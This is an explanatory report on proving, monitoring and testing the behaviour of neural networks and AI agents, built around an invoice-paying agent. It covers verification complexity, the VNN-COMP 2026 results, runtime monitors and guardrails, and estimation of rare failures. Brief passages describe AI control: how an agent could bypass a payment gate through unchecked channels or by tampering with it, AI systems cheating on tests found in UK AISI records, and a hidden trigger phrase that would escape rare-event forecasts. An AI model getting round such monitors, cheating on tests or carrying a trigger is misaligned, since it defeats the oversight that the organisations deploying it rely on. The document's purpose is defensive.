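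The company could use this kind of proof if its invoice agent contained a small network that scores fraud risk from a few numbers, such as the invoice amount and the age of the supplier's account. A verifier might prove that every invoice above $10,000 from an account less than a week old gets a high score, or that raising the amount never lowers the score.

### Why the question is NP-complete

Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Katz and colleagues stated that, for these networks, deciding whether some input in the region gives a forbidden output is NP-complete. NP-complete means that the question is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

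One can show that the question is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. The 3-SAT puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not p" is 1 − p, and "p or q or r" is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the values of the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution if the total can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

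This construction has a gap, because the network's inputs needn't be 0 or 1. With p = ½, the clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" both evaluate to 1, although they contradict each other. Katz and colleagues added a condition to keep the inputs near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that it didn't fully work in the original paper. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version. The condition ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p) = ½ does work, because it holds only when p is 0 or 1.

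The argument about short certificates also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed the forbidden input as the certificate, which anyone can check by running the network, but they didn't show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, which lists for each neuron whether its sum is positive or negative. Once these signs are fixed, each ReLU either copies its sum or outputs 0, so the network is linear on the part of the region where they hold. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, then finds a forbidden input in that part or shows that there is none, in polynomial time. It follows that if any forbidden input exists, one of reasonable length does too. The 2017 theorem now has a complete proof.

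Sälzer and Lange proved that the question stays NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of neurons between the inputs and one output. Trying every combination of signs is infeasible even for one ACAS Xu network, whose 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Like the results about transformers, this result describes the worst case, and networks built from logic puzzles are unusually hard to verify. If the region is small, many neurons in an ordinary network have the same sign throughout it, so the verifier has to consider only that sign. Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. At the time, other dedicated tools could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 ReLUs.

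NP-completeness also makes a network's violation of its specification easier to check than its compliance. A verifier can prove a violation by outputting an input that causes it, but most complexity theorists believe that compliance doesn't always have a short proof.

### Bounds and splits

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

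Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. (In fact y is the distance between a and b, so it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to work this out from the weights.)

The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second neuron, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim, so the verifier returns "don't know". The bound is too loose because the method adds two maxima that never occur together. The first neuron reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second only when a = 0 and b = 1.

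The verifier can now split the region by the sign of a − b. If a is at least b, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If we keep these expressions instead of replacing them with numbers, we get

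y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1,

because a and b cancel. Even this bound has limits. It is also true that y ≤ a + b, but knowing that y ≤ 1 doesn't prove it when a and b are both close to 0. After the split, the first case gives y = a − b, which is at most a + b because b is never negative, and the second case works the same way.

Larger networks need the same two techniques many times over. Bound propagation carries the ranges or linear expressions through the network layer by layer. Branch and bound is the loop around it:

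1. Calculate bounds on the output over the current region.
2. If the bounds prove the claim there, move on to the next region. Otherwise, search for a counterexample.
3. If the search finds none, split the region in two, by halving the range of one input or fixing the sign of one neuron, and repeat the process on each part.

The loop ends when the verifier has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. If a part fixes the signs of all the neurons, the network is linear there and linear programming gives an exact answer. A verifier that splits on signs is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time, but it may need as many as 2ⁿ parts for n neurons.

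### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

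The table gives some examples of the networks and properties. A network's parameters are its weights and the constants that its neurons add.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows the collision rules | 186 |
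| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 200 |
| Power grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The plan stays close to the grid's physical limits | 69 |
| Database and video streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Prediction errors stay small, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The image shows an obstacle at the requested distance | 21 |
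| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label | 18 |

The 94% figure depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Almost a third of them concern the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. The road image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers, so a verifier can split their input regions efficiently. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. But the designers also removed the images that a basic method could easily verify.

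Splitting seems to matter a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and calculated linear bounds but never split a region. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting may not fully explain why it found so few proofs. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came second and settled 3,108 questions.

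A separate test in the report is more informative about ordinary use because it covered 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to be robust and easy to verify. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN gave no answer for 5% of the images overall and 14% on the hardest network. That network labelled 85% of its images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 60% robust to changes of two colour steps. A network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps labelled 58% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 35% robust to changes of that size. The network with proofs for larger changes was therefore much less accurate.

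Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave wrong answers or failed to supply counterexamples, by the organisers' count. α,β-CROWN and CORA did so once each, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, 955 times. Not all of these were false proofs; a late bug in Agate, for instance, produced invalid counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to detect, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. The organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two sets of questions address this problem. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. The other set consists of networks built from 100 logic puzzles with known answers, using a construction similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof.

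Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the network rounds numbers when it runs, so an output close to the limit can fall on either side of it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the region. If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample doesn't overturn another tool's proof.

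A verifier could avoid most of these disputes by writing out a proof that a small independent program can check, as mathematicians do with Lean. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Compact proofs

Language models take texts as inputs rather than points in a box. A verifier can't list every text it has to cover, so it needs a compact description of them, such as a grammar. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats such a description as a requirement for any practical verification of language models.

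Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) started with a task small enough that every possible input can be checked. Their transformer, which has one layer and 8,320 weights, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 copies, which were right on an average of 99.92% of these inputs.

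"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves that a model's accuracy is at least some number. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights gives a number no higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the result of that calculation for one particular model. The longest such calculation runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

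Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works. Its attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest usually dominates, and the model copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the worst of them to bound the rest. This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof with about 2²¹ operations guarantees only 70.2%.

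The guarantee falls because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These do little harm in practice, but a proof that doesn't describe them has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. This assumption becomes more pessimistic as the number of components in the model grows. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained tighter bounds with shorter proofs by using a more complete explanation of small networks that learn to combine permutations.

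Unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, these bounds concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs and doesn't identify them. That wouldn't be enough for a payment rule that a single input can break.

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their proof adds up the errors in the crosscoder's description layer by layer. If a layer can magnify a difference by up to a factor of K, the error after the layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any error the layer adds. With K = 2, an error could grow a thousandfold over ten layers. The bound for the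 whole model was vacuous, meaning it ruled nothing out. The researchers obtained informative bounds only within individual layers that process each token separately.

### Components of larger language models

Other work from 2025 and 2026 has covered models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters by proving less about them. Much of it uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters.

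Attention heads determine which parts of the text a model combines. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a head keeps attending most strongly to the same token when all the embeddings shift slightly. They used 60 sentences that repeat a name to test two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had assigned the same role. For shifts of up to 0.0005, they proved that one head keeps attending most strongly to the same token in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one. For shifts of up to 0.002, they could not prove it for either head in any sentence.

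These regions are too small to cover replacing even one token. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the smallest change that would replace one token with another. The results for deeper layers aren't strict proofs, because they rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

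Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used regions large enough to include synonyms. They examined the simplified networks that researchers often use as stand-ins for part of a language model because their features are easier to interpret. For each layer of GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on the difference between the stand-in's output and the output it is supposed to reproduce. The limits were large, especially in later layers. Loose bounds were only part of the reason, because the actual differences found by attacks grew too. Retraining one stand-in lowered its limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms.

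Ladner and Althoff also verified stand-ins for a model with a billion parameters, but they could not verify any language model as a whole. They built each layer's region from sampled sentences, because the bounds become too loose when current verifiers carry a region through all the layers. The proofs for separate layers could be joined only if each layer's region contained everything the previous layer can produce. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the region they could handle was about five times too small.

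Another approach is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified how a model of GPT-2's size chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a variant with simpler arithmetic, replaced an attention head with a short program and removed every connection that the task didn't need. A solver then proved in 67 seconds that the remaining circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on each prompt would show nearly as much, but the solver also proved that small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values never change its choice. On a similar task with brackets, the method worked exactly only when Somani kept all 144 attention heads, so it doesn't always find a small circuit to verify.

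*BlockCert* (2025) covers the largest model in this group, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. It replaces a model's layers one at a time and issues a certificate for each replacement. But the certificate records how closely the replacement matched the original on a stated collection of data, so it is a measurement, not a proof about all inputs.

### Too large, not specified, or false

Suppose the company asks whether its language model's next token would stay the same if someone replaced words in a particular email with synonyms from a fixed dictionary. The question is exact, but if 30 of the words have two synonyms each, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ versions of the email, too many to run through a large model. A proof would have to cover all of them at once, and current bounds become too loose to settle the question before they reach the model's last layer. The obstacle is the model's size,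 in depth as much as in number of parameters, and better verifiers or models designed for verification could overcome it.

A better verifier might also show that the claim is false. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. For the invoice agent, the claim that no prompt makes the language model propose an unapproved payment of 20,000 dollars is also exact, but it is almost certainly false, since someone can prompt the model to write such a proposal. The gate that checks approvals can still stop the payment.

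More computing power wouldn't help prove that the model recognises fraudulent invoices, because nobody can write down the set of all texts that amount to a fraudulent invoice. "Close and on a collision course", by contrast, corresponds to ranges of ACAS Xu's five inputs. For language, researchers use substitutes for such sets. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, they generated paraphrases of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The box can contain points that correspond to no sentence, and it can miss paraphrases that nobody generated.

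Size is the main obstacle to proving narrow claims about large models. A faster verifier would not help with the broader qualities that people want from these models, such as good judgement about fraud, because there is no specification to check them against. A proof is also of little use if the specification is wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that a language model writes, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule, which a network can follow perfectly.

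## Which behaviours can be enforced while a system runs?

The company can stop its agent from making a forbidden payment without knowing whether the agent would ever attempt one, because the gate checks each payment when the agent proposes it. The gate is a monitor, a program that runs alongside another program and checks its actions. Monitors can enforce many rules that no verifier can check in advance for every program, but there are some rules they cannot enforce.

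### Checking one action at a time

Agent B from the proof of Rice's theorem sends 20,000 dollars without approval if its simulation of another program ends. No algorithm can predict in every case whether the simulation will end, but the gate works without this prediction. If the simulation never ends, no payment reaches the gate. If it ends, even after ten years, the gate receives the unapproved payment and blocks it.

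The gate only has to check whether this payment, added to the record so far, would break the rule. The record is finite, so the question is decidable. Hamlen and colleagues explain that monitors enforce undecidable rules by waiting until a forbidden event is about to occur. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because agents that can reach the bank only through the gate are a restricted family whose members all obey the rule.

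If a monitor can catch every violation of a rule, the rule must be refutable, because we could run a program on all inputs, switching between them, and the attached monitor would eventually reveal any violation. But a monitor may find the problem halfway through a job, when some of the work is hard to undo, whereas a verifier finds it before the program starts.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) gave the standard definitions of two kinds of rule. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a rule, called a property, as the set of runs that comply with it.

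- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "The agent never pays more than 10,000 dollars without approval" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can undo an unapproved payment.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still be continued into a run that complies. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is a liveness property, because however long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow.

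To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, as in the four-step proof about the gate. Proving a liveness property typically means finding a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of invoices ahead of this one in the queue.

Many rules combine safety and liveness, such as "pay every valid invoice, and never pay one twice". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into runs in P. S is a safety property because any run outside S has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in P, so every run with that beginning is also outside S. Let L contain the runs in P and the runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite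 beginning can be continued into a run in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps and can only halt the program. They can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

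- A monitor observes one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs. An example is "one supplier's prices never influence what the agent writes to another". To check this, we would need to know what the agent would have written if the prices had been different.
- A monitor can't observe the future, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will put it right later. The program might stop first.
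- A monitor that rejects a run must do so after a finite number of steps.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can ensure that the seller does nothing else before providing the service, but it can't ensure that the seller provides it, because the seller may stop.

A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a shared resource" is a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalised this by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and determined which rules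 are enforceable given that distinction.

Hamlen and colleagues add that the monitor's intervention must comply with the rule. If the agent must file a report before it stops, a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce that rule. The monitor must also intervene in time to prevent a violation. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. A monitor can detect a false signal only when the first program uses the resource again, and by then both programs have it. Detecting the false signal earlier would require solving the halting problem.

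### Monitors that change what a program does

A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. Ray gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). The monitor holds each payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases both.

A gate that must decide immediately whether to allow irreversible payments can't do this. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm. Ray requires a gate to prevent every violation and never alter a run that complies. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can determine whether a finite record is still acceptable. Letting the gate replace a forbidden action with a permitted one may make the agent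 more useful, but it doesn't let the gate enforce any more rules.

Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues consider a folder with a secret file, where every program must behave as if the file didn't exist. This rule isn't refutable, so no monitor can enforce it. But a rewriter can change the program so that its list of the folder's contents omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behaviour if it would have ignored the file anyway.

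The table applies these results to the invoice agent, assuming that the gate can allow or block each payment but not hold it back.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than 10,000 dollars without approval | safety | yes |
| The agent never pays a supplier more than 10,000 dollars a day without approval | safety | yes, with a running total for each supplier |
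| The agent eventually pays every valid invoice | liveness | no |
| The agent pays every valid invoice within 30 days | safety | no, because it can't stop the clock or make the agent pay |
| One supplier's prices never influence what the agent writes to another | compares runs | no, but the company can hide the prices from the agent |

To enforce the 30-day deadline, the company could write ordinary software that pays any valid invoice still open on day 29. That software would need an exact test for whether an invoice is valid, and it would be doing the agent's job rather than monitoring the agent.

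A gate may be able to apply a set of rules even though no algorithm can determine whether such rules will ever block anything. Ray proved this for rules with two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, which is enough to simulate any program. The question is decidable in a restricted rule language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits, and that language can still express daily spending limits.

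### A governor and a filter

Jilk, whose theorem rules out a general verifier for Good behaviour, proposes a monitor called a "deontological governor". (Deontological ethics judges actions by rules rather than by their consequences.) The governor receives the history so far and the agent's next proposed action. It passes the action on if the history would stay Good, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps it Good. Engineers could prove the governor correct once and keep using it while the agent learns or its code changes, but they would have to revise the governor's rule whenever the agent got new sensors or new ways to act.

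Melo and colleagues use a simpler mechanism, an output filter that runs a "judge" program on every input and output and replaces a rejected output with one approved in advance. The filter could enforce the daily limit only if the input included the day's earlier payments. Melo and colleagues require the model to halt, since otherwise there is no output for the judge to check. This requirement matters if the system has a duty to answer, but not for enforcing a prohibition, because a model that runs forever sends nothing through the filter.

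Both designs need a decidable rule. "Never pay a fraudulent invoice" isn't decidable until someone defines fraud exactly. The company could ask a second AI model to judge each invoice, but that model would make mistakes. Ray tested 23 models as judges of 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions. One judge, set to miss at most 10% of the malicious instructions, blocked 78% of the legitimate ones, partly because the sample was so small that the threshold had to be cautious.

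The rules must also leave the agent a permitted action at every point. If they only prohibit things, the agent can always comply by doing nothing, but rules that require actions can conflict. For example, the company might forbid both late payments and large payments without approval. If an invoice for 15,000 dollars is still unapproved on its due date, the agent breaks a rule whether or not it pays.

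Finally, the agent must not be able to alter or bypass the monitor. Schneider requires that the monitored program can't write to the monitor's memory, and that every relevant action reaches the monitor. Jilk would have the rule itself forbid tampering, but warns that this may make the rule harder to compute. The company can avoid that problem by running the gate on a separate machine and giving only the gate the bank password.

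### Shields

Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a delivery robot is sliding across ice towards a staircase, a monitor that intervenes only when the robot reaches the top step acts too late. Shielding solves this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield is a monitor that uses a model of the environment to block actions that could make a later violation unavoidable.

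In the simplest case, the model has finitely many states. We first remove the forbidden states. Then we remove any state where every available action might lead to a removed state, and repeat this step until there are no more to remove. The shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to a remaining state. Every remaining state has at least one such action, so a robot that starts in one always has a permitted move.

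The guarantee depends on the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to build such models have kept shielding from being commonly used. *RECREG* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning usually starts in an unknown environment and proposes a shield that learns which situations are dangerous.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where engineers know only a range for each probability, such as a 5–10% chance of slipping. A strategy counts as safe if it obeys the rule with the required probability, even in the worst case within those ranges. The paper proves that its shield permits every safe strategy and no others. If the ranges come from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

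### A monitor with a verified plan

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a plan that a verifier checks before the agent acts. Its rules concern the record of the agent's tool calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a check confirms that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. A language model drafted the rules from policy documents, and the researchers corrected them. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

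For each request, the agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart. A program verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that the plan never gets stuck, that it uses each tool correctly and that every path through it obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the agent can revise the plan up to eight times. While the agent works, the monitor checks every tool call and blocks violations, and the agent can see from the plan what it could do instead.

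He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks involving airline bookings, online shopping and computer files. Soteria's agents never broke a rule. Agents using the alternatives, which included three other kinds of guardrail, avoided violations in at most 93% of the tasks in any set. Soteria's perfect score is unsurprising, because the monitor blocks exactly the violations that the test counts. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

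The improvement in completed tasks is more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of the shopping tasks without a violation, compared with 47% under the best alternative. For the airline tasks, the figures were 88% and 56%, but the cost per task rose from about 33 cents to 80 cents. With Soteria, it completed 19% of the file tasks. Without any guardrail, it completed 30%, but only 12% without breaking a rule.

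The monitor was essential. GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 13 times on the airline tasks when it worked from unverified plans. Verifying the plans reduced the violations only to 10, partly because the agent didn't always follow them. The full system, which added the monitor and a library of ready-made procedures, had no violations.

One rule for the file tasks requires the agent, after writing a file, to eventually read it back. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks again when the agent reports that it has finished. Although the rule looks like a liveness property, these checks in effect enforce a safety property, "never finish before reading the file back", and the agent could still fail to finish.

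Other experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on what happens after a monitor blocks an action. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), monitors intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a case where blocking raised the success rate, because the blocked actions would have silently damaged data the task depended on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published before Soteria, concluded that no system could yet reliably turn safe individual actions into safely completed tasks at scale.

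### Actions the monitor doesn't cover

A monitor guarantees only the rule as written, which may not be what the company meant, and only for the actions it checks. Schneider discusses a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, some of which may be hard to find. The invoice agent's gate checks bank transfers. If the agent also has a company credit card or can accept contracts by email, it could commit the company to spending $50,000 without going through the gate. Improving how the gate evaluates transfers wouldn't prevent this unless the gate also checked those other actions.

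The monitor also depends on accurate information. If the airline's database wrongly shows that a customer hasn't flown yet, Soteria will allow the cancellation.

Jilk's governor likewise checks actions, not their consequences. Its designers would need to know which actions lead to bad consequences to rule them out, and no model of the physical world and human behaviour is complete enough for that. For example, a supplier may never deliver the goods even if a manager has approved the payment of 15,000 dollars.

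## What can testing measure, and with how much confidence?

The gate stops large unapproved payments, but the company also wants to know how often its agent pays the wrong supplier or accepts a fraudulent invoice. There is no exact rule for identifying fraud, but an accountant can usually recognise it in a particular case, and that is enough for a test. The company can give the agent a sample of invoices, ask the accountant to mark each result, and count the failures.

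### From "never" to "rarely"

The claim that an agent never pays a fraudulent invoice covers every possible input. If the claim is instead that the agent does so in fewer than one case in a thousand, it describes a rate, which depends on where the cases come from. The same agent could fail on 0.01% of the invoices that reach the company in an ordinary month and 40% of those that a fraud expert wrote to fool it.

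Testing a sample of cases can't establish that an agent never fails, but it can put limits on how often it fails. If each trial is a random draw from the same source as the cases the agent will meet later, the untested cases are on average like the tested ones. The number of possible cases doesn't matter. Nobody could test all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts in the earlier example, but 3,000 random draws from them are as informative about the failure rate as 3,000 from a billion prompts.

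Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this test, because the company accepts a small, known chance of a wrong answer. The test always ends if each run has a time limit.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability p, regardless of the results of the other trials. The probability that it passes all n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials, so passing them all is weak evidence against a 1% rate.

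The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, an agent used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these trials can't establish that.

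| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one failure in ten years at this volume, the company would need about 11 billion clean trials.

The 95% confidence means that an agent whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a passing agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit, since that also depends on how common agents above the limit are. The guarantee also weakens if a developer keeps adjusting the agent and repeating the test until it passes. If 14 versions all have a failure rate right at the limit, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them passes.

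One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two failures raise it to about 0.21%.

Failures that nobody notices matter more. If the accountant catches only half of the agent's mistakes, the limit after a clean test doubles to 6/n. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem in 2026 when it used a language model to search its test records for cheating. It compared the model's output with cases people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

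### Failures too rare to observe

Nobody can run 11 billion trials and have an accountant mark them, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a failure that never occurs in the test.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from the prompts most likely to produce bad behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every prompt has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. When the behaviour is a specific sentence, one can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, even if the result is one in a billion.

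The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample contains more unusual prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way, and they use this pattern to forecast the highest probability in samples up to about a thousand times larger than the ones they tested.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst of a million fails about 1.7% of the time. Someone who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

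The forecast depends heavily on the trend. If the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time instead of a third, the worst of a million prompts fails 0.3% of the time, and if it shrinks by 40%, that prompt fails 5% of the time. In practice, researchers fit the trend to several of the worst prompts, because the single worst result is partly luck. But no fit helps if the dangerous prompts have nothing in common with the near misses. An agent with a hidden trigger phrase might fail every time it reads the phrase and never come close to failing otherwise.

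In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used the model's internals to study the narrower question of how likely one particular token is to be the model's first choice for the next token when prompts are drawn from an exactly defined random source. They tested several methods on small transformers, for events with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000.

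Wu and Hilton's more successful methods use importance sampling, which draws too many dangerous cases and then corrects for this. Suppose the word "urgent" appears in one invoice in 10,000, and the agent fails on a tenth of the invoices that contain it and on no others. In a random sample of 1,000 invoices, we would probably see no failures. If we instead put "urgent" in half of the sample, the agent will fail on about 50 invoices. Invoices containing "urgent" are 5,000 times as common in this sample as in reality, so we count each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 invoices, which is the correct rate of one in 100,000. The difficulty is finding the dangerous words, which they did by calculating how changes to the prompt would affect the model's score for the target token.

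Their other methods run the model on ordinary prompts and record its internal activity just before the output. They then fit a simple probability distribution to this activity and calculate how much of the distribution would produce the rare token, even if none of the prompts did.

For two of the models, averaged over eight sources of prompts, always guessing the same probability gave errors of 6.5 and 6.9, where 0 is perfect. The better of the two methods based on internal activity gave errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and importance sampling gave errors between 2.2 and 3.3.

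*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out problems with both approaches. For the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the failure, so it estimates zero, which is the most dangerous error. Methods based on internal activity tend to overestimate rare events because they assume that parts of the activity vary independently when they don't.

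The paper's alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose we can score each prompt by how close it comes to causing a failure. We first find the score that one prompt in ten exceeds, then the score that one in ten of those prompts exceeds, and so on. If only prompts that score above the ninth level cause a failure, the probability of failure is about one in a billion, but each step only requires us to measure a probability of one in ten.

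The company can't yet use most of this work for its question about fraud. Importance sampling requires the exact probability of each possible input, and nobody knows those probabilities for next month's invoices. Forecasting from the worst prompts needs only a sample of inputs, so it is closer to practical use.

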